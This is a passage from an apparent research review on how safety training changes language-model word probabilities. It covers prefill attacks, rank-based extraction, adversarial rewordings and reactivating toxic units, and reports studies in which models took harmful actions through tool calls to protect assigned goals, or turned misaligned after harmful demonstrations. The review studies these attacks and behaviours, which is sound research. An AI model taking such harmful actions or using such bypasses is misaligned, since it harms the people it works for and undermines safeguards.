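| Gemma 3 27B | +0.577 | 79% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | +0.235 | 62% |
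| Qwen 2.5 14B | +0.662 | 83% |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | +0.584 | 79% |

Nguyen reports that the bias grows with model size within each family, and names Gemma 3 4B, whose bias was slightly negative, as the only exception. But the growth in these six values is less regular than Nguyen describes, since the 14B Qwen model scored higher than the 32B one.

Prompt format and low coverage, two common problems with paired comparisons, matter little here. The aligned models received the prompts both in plain text, as the base models did, and in their chat templates, and the templates did not consistently strengthen the bias. "Heads" and "tails" together received a median of 91% of the next-word probability, and never less than 56%.

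The scores still can't be used to distinguish displacement from suppression, because they leave out all other words. Suppose a base model gives each outcome a probability of 0.455 and all other words a combined 0.09, in line with the median coverage. Training could produce a preference of 83 to 17, the average for Qwen 2.5 14B, simply by dividing the weight of the harmful outcome by 4.9 or by multiplying the weight of the harmless outcome by 4.9.

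| | Harmful outcome | Harmless outcome | Other words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.455 | 0.455 | 0.090 |
| After lowering the harmful outcome | 0.146 | 0.713 | 0.141 |
| After raising the harmless outcome | 0.164 | 0.804 | 0.032 |

The probability of the other words rises under suppression and falls under displacement. Nguyen measured the probabilities needed to distinguish the two, so a reanalysis could determine which occurred for each pair without running new prompts.

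The near-zero bias of the base models also limits what suppression could mean in this setting. Because these models had no preference for harmful tasks, a frame that completely undid the effect of training would only return an aligned model to treating the coin as fair.

### A preference outside the assistant's answer

The result is more interesting because the next word here is part of the user's message, and developers normally train a chat model only on the assistant's words. If safety training changed only the first few words of an answer, the odds between the harmful and benign words should have stayed even. The result counts against the strictest version of shallow alignment, though it is little evidence of what happens after a harmful opening.

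Safety examples pair harmful requests with refusals, so one possible explanation is that a model indirectly learns about users from them. Nguyen points out that this would have the opposite effect, because a model that had learned that users often make harmful requests should lean towards the harmful task.

The bias also correlates with the assistant's own preferences. Nguyen asked the six models in the first table which of the two tasks they would rather do, and the harmless task was the more likely answer in all 1,200 prompts. Pairs with a larger margin between the two answers tended to produce a larger coin-flip bias. The correlation was positive in every model and +0.46 when Nguyen pooled them. That accounts for about a fifth of the variation in the bias, so much of it must come from something else.

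In OLMo 3.1 32B Instruct, the model in which the bias appeared after DPO, the bias rose from +0.10 in the base version to +0.40. Nguyen also read preferences from the model's intermediate layers with the logit lens, a method that applies the final output step to an earlier layer. The base version already had a bias of up to +0.31 late in the network, but its last layers cancelled most of it. Supervised fine-tuning removed much of this internal bias, although the output hardly changed. DPO then produced a larger internal bias, about +0.60 at its peak, and most of it reached the output. In this case, the base model had suppressed a preference for the harmless task. Comparing only output probabilities would not have revealed that preference or the effect of supervised fine-tuning.

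Nguyen also tested models that other researchers had fine-tuned on narrow sets of bad advice. If this training only removed a layer of suppression, the bias should fall to the base model's level and stop there. In Llama 3.1 8B, it fell to −0.01 after training on bad medical advice, but to −0.14 after bad advice on extreme sports and −0.17 after risky financial advice. The last two models had come to prefer harmful tasks, so the fine-tuning probably taught them something new. In Qwen 2.5 14B, the bias fell from +0.62 to about +0.11 after training on sports or financial advice, which is compatible with a partial return to the base model's level.

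### Moral and immoral framing in base models

*Are base models aligned by default?*, an unreviewed web post, compares frames, which the coin-flip study does not. Its author wrote 28 scenarios in which a user asks an AI system for something improper, such as a phishing email or fabricated survey data. The opening described the speaker as moral, as immoral, or not at all, and each scenario ended with "I would choose to". The author compared five Qwen3 base models' probabilities for prosocial verbs such as "refuse" and "decline" with their probabilities for antisocial verbs such as "write" and "draft".

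| Qwen3 base model | Prosocial mass, no description | Antisocial mass, no description | Prosocial share, no description | Rise in share from immoral to moral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 0.002 | 0.150 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| 1.7B | 0.052 | 0.107 | 0.37 | 0.50 |
| 4B | 0.060 | 0.069 | 0.55 | 0.75 |
| 8B | 0.069 | 0.034 | 0.67 | 0.84 |
| 14B | 0.115 | 0.035 | 0.76 | 0.81 |

The prosocial share is the part of the two lists' combined probability that goes to prosocial verbs. Without a description of the speaker, this share rose steadily with model size. Larger models also responded much more strongly to the description. Results were similar for two other word pairs, virtuous/wicked and good/evil. Without the scenario, both lists had almost no probability, so the verbs were not simply common continuations of "I would choose to".

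In the phishing scenario, the 14B base model's prosocial share fell from 0.88 with no description to 0.06 with the immoral one. The log-odds of antisocial to prosocial verbs rose by 4.74, from −1.99 to +2.75. These results fill the base model's two cells in the two-by-two design. Without results for the aligned version, nobody can tell whether safety training would have changed the size of the shift.

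Suppose the aligned version started at −5.00. If the immoral description shifted it by the same 4.74, it would end at −0.26, and the full effect of training would remain even though the model would be close to evenly split. If it ended at +2.75, the description would have completely undone the effect. Alibaba has released aligned Qwen3 models in several of these sizes, so the missing half of the experiment should be easy to run.

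Paired comparisons can also suggest displacement that safety training did not cause. Neither the 1.7B nor the 14B model had gone through safety training, yet antisocial mass fell from 0.107 in the smaller model to 0.035 in the larger, while prosocial mass rose from 0.052 to 0.115. By the b/r test this looks like displacement, because prosocial mass would have risen only 8%, to 0.056, if the other words had kept their relative odds. Larger models may be better at predicting how a decent person would respond, or they may have learned more from chatbot text in their training data.

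Most of the prosocial verbs in the word lists are refusals, and "help" is counted as antisocial, so the experiment mainly measures refusal against compliance. The author recorded only the 20 most likely tokens and gave any other word a probability of zero. In a scenario about plagiarism, the 14B model had a prosocial share of 1.00, but the listed verbs made up only about 1% of the recorded probability. In the phishing scenario, "comply" was the most likely word after the immoral description, at 16%, but it was on neither list.

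The author is cautious about the larger claim and doubts whether it makes sense to call a base model aligned, since such a model only completes text. The framing results support that caution. In the phishing scenario, the 14B model favoured refusal by default but compliance once the text described an immoral speaker.

A word can also be improbable after pretraining for reasons unrelated to refusal. If a base model rarely uses a charged word, removing the refusals from its aligned version will not make the word common. Morgin.ai's unreviewed 2026 post on what it calls the "flinch" makes a related claim in its title, *Even 'uncensored' models can't say what they want*. A low probability in an aligned model is therefore weak evidence of suppression unless the base model gave the word a higher probability.

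### Refused answers to cultural questions

*How Safety Training Suppresses Cultural Knowledge in LLMs* (Zahraei, Tur and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a model that refuses to answer a question still has an answer in its word probabilities. The researchers asked 26 models how people in 16 countries of the Middle East and North Africa would answer 864 questions from two large opinion surveys. They classed 29 questions as sensitive, on topics such as homosexuality, domestic violence and religious tolerance.

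When a model refused, the researchers took its probabilities at the first word of the refusal, kept only those for the valid answer options, and rescaled them to sum to one. Suppose the options run from 1 to 4 and have rescaled probabilities of 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4. The average answer is 3.0. If the survey average is 3.3, the difference is a tenth of the scale's range, and the score is 0.9.

On the sensitive questions, these unexpressed answers scored 0.718 on average, compared with 0.690 for the answers the models gave freely. The unexpressed answers were also closer to the full spread of human responses, and the pattern held in 19 of the 23 aligned models. Zahraei and colleagues conclude that safety training mostly blocks an accurate answer without erasing it.

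This resembles suppression, with refusals gaining the probability that the answers lose. If training moved 95% of the probability in the example to refusal words, the four options would have probabilities of 0.005, 0.01, 0.015 and 0.02, and rescaling them would recover the original proportions. But the comparison is between refused and answered prompts in aligned models, so it can't show that the proportions match the base model's.

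The difference in scores is also small, at 0.028 on a four-point scale. It could come partly from the choice of questions, because models refused often on homosexuality, where they were reasonably accurate, and answered readily on gender equality, where they were often wrong. When the researchers used independent ratings to widen the sensitive group to 222 questions, the added questions did not show the difference in average scores. They take this to mean that the effect is specific to the topics that safety training targets, which is plausible but hard to distinguish from chance with only 29 questions in the original group.

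The results by training stage offer some further support. In OLMo 3 32B, the refusal rate on sensitive questions rose from 9.3% after supervised fine-tuning to 18.6% after DPO and 35.7% after reinforcement learning. The accuracy of the answers it gave rose from 0.599 to 0.670 and then stayed about the same. Training evidently did not make those answers less accurate, although the questions the model still answered may have been easier. The study included the OLMo base model, so a more direct test would be to compare its option probabilities with those of the later versions on each question.

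Each question came in three forms. The first asked for the model's own answer, the second asked it to answer as a person of a given nationality, and the third asked how an average person of that nationality would respond. The third form reduced refusals and improved accuracy on sensitive questions but had little effect on other questions. It barely helped base models, which rarely refused. So a fairly mild change in framing removed some of the effect of training.

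However, the recovery was incomplete. Asking about an average person brought the models' average answers closer to the survey's but made their answers less varied. By one measure, the distance between the models' full distribution and the human one rose slightly, from 0.435 to 0.451. If the frame had only revealed an intact distribution, there would be no obvious reason for the answers to become less varied. The frame seems to have also changed the answers, perhaps because the word "average" invites a typical response.

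Zahraei and colleagues also strengthened or removed a model's internal refusal signal during generation, which moved its refusal rate anywhere between 0% and 100%. With the signal removed, the model gave the answer that its probabilities had indicated. This is better evidence for a blocked answer than the difference in scores, because it tests the same question with and without the block.

### Safety framing and answers supported by evidence

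The frames discussed so far made refused or improper answers more likely. In *The Wrong Kind of Right*, Deng, Feng and colleagues (2026) studied a frame with the opposite effect. They built 2,032 pairs of short stories in which somebody has clearly done something wrong, each followed by a question about that person. In only one version, the person belongs to a group that a stereotype associates with the behaviour. The evidence is the same in both versions, and the correct answer is always "yes".

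They counted how often a model got the second version right but the stereotype version wrong. The rate was between 4.7% and 18.9% in 25 aligned models and zero for human annotators. They then added a sentence before the stereotype version to say that it is not okay to assume the stereotype. The rate rose in every model, for example by 64.3 percentage points in Llama 3.2 3B, 11.7 in GPT-5.5 and 2.6 in Claude Sonnet 4.6.

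Deng and colleagues see this as a safety rule overriding evidence, since the story supports the answer without any assumption. The models could also have treated the added sentence as an ordinary instruction and followed it too literally. The researchers added it only to the stereotype version and tested it only on aligned models. Adding a similar sentence to the other version, and testing base models with it, would show how much of the rise is due to safety training.

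They did compare base and aligned models without the added sentence. The table also shows how often the aligned models make the reverse error of getting only the stereotype version right.

| | Base model, error on stereotype version | Aligned model, error on stereotype version | Aligned model, reverse error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.3% | 6.2% | 6.2% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 4.6% | 6.3% | 4.4% |
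| Mistral 7B v0.3 | 12.3% | 5.7% | 9.3% |

Deng and colleagues treat the Mistral result as inconclusive because the base version answered "no" to most questions. They attribute the rise in the other two models to training. The reverse errors make this doubtful for Llama, whose aligned version made both errors equally often. It said "yes" less often in general and showed no net tendency to protect the stereotyped group. Llama's base version answered 98.4% of the non-stereotype questions correctly, and its aligned version 67.9%. Since "yes" is always the correct answer, a base model could score as well by saying "yes" to nearly everything. For Gemma, the two error rates differ in the expected direction, but not significantly. The base models also answered in a different format from the aligned ones.

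The evidence from inside the models fits suppression better. Using the logit lens on 30 errors per model, Deng and colleagues found that an intermediate layer had favoured "yes" before the final "no" in 87% of cases for Llama, 50% for Mistral and 97% for Gemma. This never happened in 30 control pairs that the model answered correctly. When they switched off ten attention heads, components that pass information between positions in a text, the correct answer returned in 83% of the errors for Llama and 80% for Mistral, but only 17% for Gemma, even though Gemma had changed from "yes" to "no" most often.

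If this is suppression, it extends beyond harmful words, because "yes" was the true answer and the story justified it. Safety training seems to have made the word less likely in contexts that looked sensitive. A fixed list of harmful words would miss this effect if it left out "yes", but would count many true and harmless answers as harm if it included the word.

### From word preferences to actions

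These comparisons would matter less if a word's probability had little to do with what the model does next. Jaipersaud and Creager (2026), in *Characterizing When Language Models Take Harmful Actions to Protect Their Assigned Goals*, tested this connection in one aligned model, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct. They paired 14 goals with 18 harmful acts to make 252 conflicts in which the model can keep its goal only by committing the harmful act. The model first chose between the two options with a single letter, and the difference between the letters' logits measured the strength of its preference.

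These preferences were fairly systematic. Separate comparisons of the goals by importance and the harms by severity explained about 56% of the variation in held-out conflicts. In 135 of the 252 conflicts, the model took the harmful action nearly every time.

To link the letter to an action, Jaipersaud and Creager sometimes let the model choose and sometimes inserted the choice themselves. They then told it to act by calling one of two simulated tools. After an inserted harmful choice, it took the harmful action about 98% of the time, and after an inserted refusal, about 3%. The probability of a harmful action was therefore close to a simple function of w, the probability of the harmful choice:

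p(harmful action) ≈ 0.034 + 0.947 × w

With w at 0.5, for instance, the formula gives 0.51. In this narrow setting, word probabilities predict behaviour very well.

Adding the strength of the model's original preference to the formula hardly improved its predictions of what the model did after a choice was inserted. A single inserted letter was apparently enough to override that preference. This fits the idea that much of the effect of training lies in the initial choice, but the experiment had no base model for comparison, and the instruction to act may have made the model more likely to be consistent with the letter.

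The link was weaker when Jaipersaud and Creager rewrote 94 of the conflicts as short fictional scenarios and again asked for a single letter. The model became much less likely to choose harm. By their fitted line, a conflict that had left it evenly split now had odds of about 1,900 to 1 against the harmful choice. A fictional setting is therefore not always an adversarial frame, and researchers need to check whether theirs makes the harmful choice more or less likely. The ranking of the conflicts changed less, with a correlation of 0.69 between the two versions.

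They then kept the scenarios the same and changed only the form of the answer. In some answers the model chose neither option, so the table lists separately how often it chose one and how often that choice was harmful.

| Form of answer | Chose one of the two options | Harmful share of those choices | Harmful share of all answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single letter | 100% | 37.5% | 37.5% |
| One sentence | 91.7% | 52.1% | 47.8% |
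| Tool call | 86.9% | 84.9% | 73.8% |

The model made about twice as many harmful tool calls as the letter probabilities alone would predict. Selecting a harmful tool from a list may be easier for the model than stating a harmful choice, or its safety training may have contained few examples of tool use.

In the most realistic version, the model had to search a simulated mailbox to discover the conflict. Only 2.8% of runs ended in the harmful action, but 84% reached neither outcome. Among the runs that did reach an outcome, about 18% were harmful. A low rate of harm can thus come from the model failing to complete the task, which neither account of safety training is meant to explain.

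These results suggest using the same form of answer in all four cells of the two-by-two design and treating log-odds mainly as a way to rank situations. They also suggest including some freely generated text, because a preference measured at one word can be accurate for that word but still badly underestimate how often the model acts on that preference.

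## What models write after a prefilled opening

Researchers who study prefilling usually let the model finish its answer, then classify the whole text by searching it for refusal phrases or asking a second model whether it is harmful. They report a refusal rate or an attack success rate, which is the share of attempts that end in a harmful answer.

Both rates are direct evidence about persistence, because a harmful prefill is an adversarial frame and the text after it is what a user would receive. They also reveal changes too small to notice at one position. If a model has a 1% chance of starting a refusal at each token after a harmful opening, it appears to comply almost completely at any single position, but its chance of refusing within 50 tokens is 1 − 0.99^50, or about 39%.

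The rates, like any count of harmful output, can't show where the lost probability went. A finished answer contains only the words the model chose, so it doesn't show the relative probabilities of the others.

### Refusal at different depths

Zhang, Estornell and colleagues (2025), in *Any-Depth Alignment*, measured how refusal changes with the length of the prefill. They had a deliberately misaligned GPT model answer harmful requests from four public test sets. Its answers averaged more than 3,500 tokens. They then prefilled the replies of nine open-weight chat models and Claude Sonnet 4 with up to the first 2,500 tokens of these answers, and searched the next 50 tokens each model wrote for a refusal.

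On AdvBench, one of the test sets, a prefill of 25 tokens cut refusal rates from about 100% to below 10%, even in recent models such as OpenAI's gpt-oss. Claude Sonnet 4 refused less than 25% of the time after a prefill of 100 tokens, and between 0% and 15% of the time with longer prefills. After 500 tokens, Gemma 2 9B refused 0.4% of the time on AdvBench and at most 1.3% on the other sets. If the chance of a refusal is the same at every token, a rate of 10% over 50 tokens means a chance of about 0.2% per token.

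In *Exposing the Systematic Vulnerability of Open-Weight Models to Prefill Attacks*, Struppek, Gleave and Pelrine (2026) found that prefilling worked consistently against all the major contemporary open-weight models.

These results fit shallow alignment well, but they don't show that the models returned to their base versions' preferences. Zhang and colleagues tested only aligned models, so we don't know how often the base versions would have broken off after the same openings. The earlier Bayes calculation also shows that a strong enough opening can make most answers harmful even when the full log-odds gap between the aligned and base models remains.

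An answer can also be harmless without being a refusal. When Qi and colleagues prefilled Llama-2-7B-Chat's answers with 40 harmful tokens, GPT-4 judged 57% of the answers harmful. The other 43% could include refusals, vague answers and off-topic text. Safety training may have caused some of these, but estimating how many would require the base model's rate of harmful answers after the same 40 tokens.

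### Recovering a refusal deep in an answer

Zhang and colleagues also found that the model often stopped and refused when they repeated the chat template's header, which marks the start of the model's turn, in the middle of a harmful answer. Their defence, which doesn't change the model's weights, repeats the header at intervals, lets the model write up to 20 tokens on a separate branch, and ends the answer if that branch contains a refusal.

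With this check, Gemma 2 9B refused 79.2% to 93.6% of the time after 500 harmful tokens, depending on the test set. Claude Sonnet 4's refusal rate returned to 90% or more at every depth. On seven ordinary benchmarks, Gemma refused at most 0.6% of the time with the check in place, so the header does not trigger refusals indiscriminately. The method worked less well on models with weaker alignment, such as a distilled DeepSeek model, although a simple classifier could still detect harm from that model's internal state at the header.

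These results are consistent with the simplest form of the suppression account, which predicts that a harmful opening will restore the base model's preferences for the words that follow. But the model still refuses when the header is repeated, even with the harmful text in its context. The opening therefore did not undo the safety training, and the model mostly applied its tendency to refuse at the start of a turn.

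This is roughly what we would expect from shallow alignment, because refusal training teaches the model to refuse at exactly that point. More surprisingly, the habit carries over to conversations that already contain hundreds of tokens of compliance, even though ordinary training data rarely includes such conversations. Persistence therefore depends on position in the text as well as on the model, and a single refusal rate "after a prefill" can hide the effect of position.

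The experiment lacks a control that tests whether the base version of Gemma also refuses after a repeated header. Repeating the header starts a new reply in a conversation that contains a harmful request, and some base models decline most such requests. If base Gemma also refused, the recovery would be weaker evidence about safety training.

### Training on answers that turn back

Ordinary safety training can make a harmful answer rare just by making its opening rare, and a prefill supplies the opening. To make the rest of the answer less likely too, Qi and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B-Chat on 256 examples, each containing a harmful request, the beginning of a harmful answer, and a refusal. The refusal came first, as usual, in half of the training draws and after 1 to 100 tokens of the harmful answer in the other half. Training raised the probability of the refusal but not of the harmful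 text before it. The researchers also mixed in harmless instructions paired with the model's original answers, to change its ordinary behaviour as little as possible.

| Harmful tokens prefilled | Attack success before | Attack success after |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 42.1% | 2.8% |
| 10 | 51.5% | 2.9% |
| 20 | 56.1% | 3.4% |
| 40 | 57.0% | 4.5% |

The training also greatly increased the KL divergence from the base model at later positions in harmful answers, where ordinary safety training had left the probabilities almost unchanged. Most of the change probably comes from refusals, because the new examples taught the model to refuse.

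The model also became more resistant to attacks that don't use prefills. On AdvBench, the success rate of attacks that add an optimised string of characters to the request fell from 65.6% to 19.0%. On another test set, the success rate of attacks that vary the sampling settings fell from 84.3% to 1.0%. The model's general usefulness declined slightly, with its win rate in a standard comparison with an older OpenAI model falling from 51.8% to 49.5%.

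Every prefill in the table is shorter than 100 tokens, which is within the range that the training covered. Zhang and colleagues tested this kind of training with longer prefills. After 500 harmful tokens, a version of Gemma 2 9B with recovery training refused between 47.0% and 61.3% of the time, while the ordinary version almost never refused. They conclude that recovery training only moves the point of failure deeper, which is a fair concern if an attacker can supply text of any length. The results are still somewhat encouraging about what training can do to a model's probabilities, because the trained model refused about half the time at five times the trained depth.

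### Why probability and rank can disagree

*Matching Ranks Over Probability Yields Truly Deep Safety Alignment*, an ICML 2026 paper, argues that a low success rate after recovery training can be misleading. The training makes a refusal the most likely continuation of a harmful opening, but harmful candidates can remain among the 20 most likely next words, so someone who controls which words the model outputs can still extract harmful content.

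Rank and probability can diverge because one very likely word lowers the probability of all the others without changing their order. Suppose that after a harmful opening, a refusal word has a probability of 0.005, a harmful word 0.50 and a benign word 0.20, with the remainder spread thinly over the rest of the vocabulary. Recovery training then raises the refusal word's logit by 9 and leaves the other logits unchanged.

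| | Refusal word | Harmful word | Benign word |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 0.005 | 0.500 | 0.200 |
| After | 0.976 | 0.012 | 0.005 |

The harmful word is now about 41 times less likely, but it has dropped only from first place to second and is still 2.5 times as likely as the benign word. Young's remedy would have the same effect. Such a model would match the idea behind the suppression account quite closely, with the old preferences intact underneath a refusal.

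However, a place among the top 20 is weak evidence that a real model is like this. Vocabularies contain many thousands of tokens, and when the first word is nearly certain, the twentieth may have a probability of one in a million. If training displaced a harmful word from first place to fifteenth, behind a dozen benign ones, the word would still be on the list. A person who picks among 20 words also supplies up to 4.3 bits of information at each step (the base-2 logarithm of 20), so part of the harmful content may come from that person's choices. To tell the accounts apart, a researcher would need to compare the order of the harmful and benign words with their order in the base model.

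The paper's remedy, PRESTO, trains models to match the ranks in the recovery data as well as the probabilities. In practice, it penalises attention, the mechanism by which a model draws on earlier text, when it falls on the harmful prefilled tokens. Across three open models, this improved the average score on StrongREJECT, which measures how harmful answers are, by up to 4.7 times under the rank-based attack. This suggests that harmful words had stayed near the top of the rankings partly because the models were still drawing heavily on the harmful opening.

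### Harmful reachability

A refusal rate based on one answer per request says nothing about the answers the model nearly gave. Kapoor, Fortes and colleagues (2026), in *Refusal Is Not Robustness*, propose measuring those too. Their harmful reachability is the total probability of all harmful continuations of a given length:

H_L(prompt) = sum of p(continuation | prompt) over all harmful continuations of L tokens

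The harmful mass from earlier sections can be extended from one word to L words. Nobody can calculate this longer version exactly, because the number of continuations is the vocabulary size raised to the power L. Kapoor and colleagues estimate it with a small tree of continuations. At each step, they keep the most likely tokens until these cover a set share of the probability, up to a maximum number of branches. A judge model labels the text at the end of each branch, and they count the discarded probability as "unknown".

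A tree with two steps and two branches per step shows the calculation. Suppose the first word opens a refusal with probability 0.90 or a compliant answer with probability 0.08. The tree omits the remaining 0.02. After the refusal opening, the model continues refusing with probability 0.97 and turns to harmful text with probability 0.01. After the compliant opening, it writes harmful text with probability 0.70 and harmless text with probability 0.20.

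| Path | Calculation | Probability | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal, then refusal | 0.90 × 0.97 | 0.873 | Safe |
| Refusal, then harmful text | 0.90 × 0.01 | 0.009 | Harmful |
| Compliance, then harmful text | 0.08 × 0.70 | 0.056 | Harmful |
| Compliance, then harmless text | 0.08 × 0.20 | 0.016 | Safe |
| Discarded | the remainder | 0.046 | Unknown |

The estimated reachability is 0.009 + 0.056 = 0.065. If all the discarded text were harmful, reachability would be 0.111, so the true value is between 0.065 and 0.111. A test that always takes the model's most likely word would follow only the first path and record a perfect refusal.

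Kapoor and colleagues applied the method to four aligned models and 100 harmful requests from JailbreakBench. They also measured the highest reachability that any of 18 fixed adversarial rewordings produced.

| Model | Harmful answers when taking the likeliest word | Reachability, plain request | Highest reachability, 18 rewordings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B v0.3 | 0% | 0.211 | 0.782 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 0% | 0.004 | 0.906 |
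| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0% | 0.004 | 0.907 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0% | 0.002 | 0.144 |

All four models look equally safe in the first column, although Mistral's reachability is about a hundred times Llama's. Under adversarial rewording, the Qwen models went from almost no harmful mass to more than Mistral, while Llama started slightly below Qwen and ended far below it. Little harmful mass in ordinary use is therefore a poor guide to persistence. An ordinary success rate would also have missed the differences among Mistral and the two Qwen models, because at least one rewording drew a harmful answer to every request from all three.

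Reachability predicts behaviour reasonably well. For 540 combinations of request and rewording per model, the researchers sampled 100 complete answers and had a different judge label them. The models gave harmful answers more often to combinations with higher reachability, with rank correlations between 0.53 and 0.73.

The absolute values deserve more caution. At least some of the experiments used a tree with two branches per step and eight steps, which gives at most 256 continuations. Eight tokens are often too few to tell whether an answer is harmful or has only begun to comply. The 0% for Mistral is also surprising, because the same aligned model complied with most clearly harmful requests in *Refuse without Refusal*. Different requests, prompts or judges could explain the gap, but the 0% clearly doesn't hold for that model in general.

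This method could test where the probability went if it were changed in two ways. A judge would label each branch as harmful, benign, a refusal or other, and the researcher would build trees for both a base model and its aligned version after the same opening. That would give a version of b/r for short passages instead of single words. Base models spread their probability more widely, so they would need much larger trees. With only two branches per step, most of a base model's probability could end up in the unknown group.

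### Models that notice inserted text

All of these tests assume that a model treats a prefill as its own words. Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) tested this assumption in *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, a study with the UK AI Security Institute. They distinguish detection, where the model correctly says that somebody inserted text, from resistance, where it moves away from the inserted text and back towards its usual answer.

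The researchers used harmless choices, such as independent or blockbuster video games, because a model that breaks off from a harmful opening may have noticed that it didn't write the opening, or may simply be refusing harmful content. They kept only questions that a model answered the same way in all seven rewordings. They then inserted text favouring the other option into the model's reasoning, the start of its answer, or an earlier turn, and afterwards asked the model whether any of its text had been inserted.

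Claude Opus 4.5 detected between 9% and 35% of these insertions, depending on where they were, and never flagged its own text. Under the most favourable questioning, it detected 95% of insertions in its reasoning. Only four of the eight models had detection rates above chance.

Across models and conditions, whether a model detected an insertion was almost unrelated to whether it resisted it, with a correlation of 0.08. When the insertion was in its reasoning, Opus 4.5 returned to its own preference in 48.6% of cases, but in about half of these it did not report an insertion. When the insertion was at the start of the answer, the opposite mismatch was more common, with the model identifying the text as foreign but going along with it in 28% of cases. Differences in style mainly affected detection, and disagreement with the model's preference mainly affected resistance.

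This is fairly reassuring for research on persistence. If a model returns to its usual answer mainly because the inserted text conflicts with its preference, its return is evidence that the preference survived, which is what a prefill test is meant to measure. But a model that returns because it detects that the text was inserted might continue a harmful answer it had begun itself, in which case the test would overstate persistence.

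Noticing an insertion should make a model more likely to break off, so awareness of the prefill can't easily explain the low refusal rates that Zhang and colleagues measured. It could more easily explain high refusal rates in recent models. When Wang and colleagues gave Opus 4.5 transcripts in which the assistant had already begun seriously misaligned actions, the model disowned the earlier turns in 88% of cases. They had no comparable transcripts that Opus 4.5 had written itself, so we don't know how often it would disown its own turns.

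False alarms, in which a model denies writing its own text, can be very common. On transcripts of software tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 denied writing nearly everything, including most of its own successful work. Some models were more likely to accept successful work as their own than failed work. Opus 4.5 also cited hidden formatting tags that the testing software had added to another model's messages, and detection rates changed substantially after the researchers removed the tags. *Prefill awareness*, an earlier forum post by four of the same researchers, including Africa and Souly, had called the ability to detect prefills inconsistent, shallow and rarely spontaneous.

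A harmless prefill by the same outside writer as the harmful ones would be a useful control in safety tests. If the aligned model also stops continuing that text, some of its apparent resistance to harmful prefills is a reaction to an unfamiliar style. Testers could also take the harmful openings from the model's own occasional harmful answers, which removes the difference in style.

### Harmful content and the invitation to continue

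A harmful prefill both shows the model harmful text and prompts it to continue that text. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) separated the two in *Harmful Content Is Not Enough*. They gave models eight pieces of reckless financial or sporting advice and then asked questions on other subjects. The same advice appeared in one condition as earlier answers in a pattern for the model to continue, and in the other as documents to consult.

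In Gemini 3.1 Pro, the share of misaligned answers was 30.0 percentage points higher in the first condition than in the second for financial advice, and 31.6 points higher for sports. With the documents, fewer than 1% of answers were misaligned. Another experiment kept the document format and varied whether the advice was harmful and whether the prompt included an instruction to follow its style and attitude. The table gives the share of misaligned answers to questions unrelated to the advice.

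| | Finance | Sports |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful advice, no request to follow it | 0.0% | 1.4% |
| Harmful advice, request to follow it | 54.3% | 54.3% |
| Safe advice, no request to follow it | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Safe advice, request to follow it | 0.0% | 0.0% |

Neither factor had much effect alone. In some models, the apparent source of the advice also mattered. Grok 4.1 gave misaligned answers in 35.2% of cases after harmful financial advice in the assistant's turns, but in less than 2% after the same advice from a software tool. Gemini, when asked to continue, followed harmful text about equally whether it came from the assistant's earlier turns or from a tool. GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Qwen3.5 showed no difference between demonstrations and documents.

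The experiment measured how bad advice spreads to unrelated questions, not whether a model refuses after a prefill. It also had no base models, and Liu and colleagues acknowledge that ordinary instruction-following would produce the same pattern. Still, it casts doubt on one common reading of prefill results, that harmful words in the context revive an old preference by themselves. A model that continues a harmful prefill may be finishing the answer in the same manner, as it does with any half-finished answer.

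Researchers could check this by giving both models the same harmful passage twice, once as the opening of the model's own answer and once as a quotation in the user's message. If the aligned model's log-odds move close to the base model's only in the first case, then the need to continue an answer consistently undoes the change made by safety training, and exposure to harmful text alone does not.

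## Evidence from model internals and further training

Because the softmax depends only on differences between logits, output probabilities can't show whether training weakened whatever made a harmful word likely, or left it intact and added something that counteracts it. In the second case, a new prompt or a little more training might bring the harmful word back. To tell these cases apart, researchers study a model's weights and its activations, which are the numbers the network calculates as it turns text into logits.

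A linear probe is a simple classifier trained to read one property, such as whether a request is harmful, from a model's activations. It can show that the activations contain this information, but not that the model uses it. Changing some activations while the model runs, called activation patching, can show that the model uses the information, provided the output doesn't change merely because the patch disrupted the model.

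### Toxic words after DPO

Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, used DPO to make GPT-2 medium and Llama 2 7B write less toxic text. Each training example paired an ordinary continuation of a Wikipedia sentence with a toxic one. The models learned to avoid certain words without learning to refuse requests, so the experiment is unusually relevant to the question of which words gain probability when harmful words lose it.

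Each layer of GPT-2 contains a block of several thousand units, and each unit has a key vector k and a value vector v. The better the key matches the current activations x, the more of the value vector the unit adds to them:

block output = sum over all units of σ(x · k) × v

Here σ is a function that stays close to zero when the match is poor. Adding a value vector raises the logits of some words and lowers those of others. Lee and colleagues trained a probe to recognise toxic comments and selected the 128 value vectors closest to the probe's direction. Many of these raised the logits of obscenities and insults. Subtracting just one of them from the activations in the last layer made GPT-2's output less toxic.

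DPO roughly halved the toxicity of GPT-2's text but hardly changed its weights. Each set of weights, including the toxic value vectors, kept almost exactly its original direction. Many tiny changes in earlier layers added up to a shift in the activations, which no longer matched the keys of the toxic units. In Llama 2, whose units have an additional gate, DPO largely turned the toxic units off. When the researchers made a handful of these units easier to activate again, toxicity returned.

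| Toxicity score | GPT-2 | Llama 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Before DPO | 0.453 | 0.359 |
| After DPO | 0.208 | 0.138 |
| After reactivating toxic units | 0.458 | 0.217 to 0.244 |

The return of toxicity is good evidence that the components behind toxic words survived training, as the suppression account predicts. The full recovery in GPT-2 is slightly weaker evidence than it seems, because strengthening a unit enough could make a model toxic without restoring the original calculation. Applying the same change to the original GPT-2 would show how much of the effect arises this way. In Llama 2, between a third and a half of the lost toxicity came back, so training may also have changed something these few units do not control.

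Lee and colleagues also list GPT-2's five most likely next words for three prompts. An obscenity ranked first in all three before DPO, and third or fourth afterwards. After "So I'm starting to think she's full of", the words "it" and "herself" stayed in the same order, but "surprises" moved ahead of "something". Pure suppression can't reorder two harmless words. Three chosen examples without probabilities are weak evidence, but they show that a model can keep its old components even when its word probabilities don't follow the suppression pattern exactly.

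### Recognising harm after a prefill

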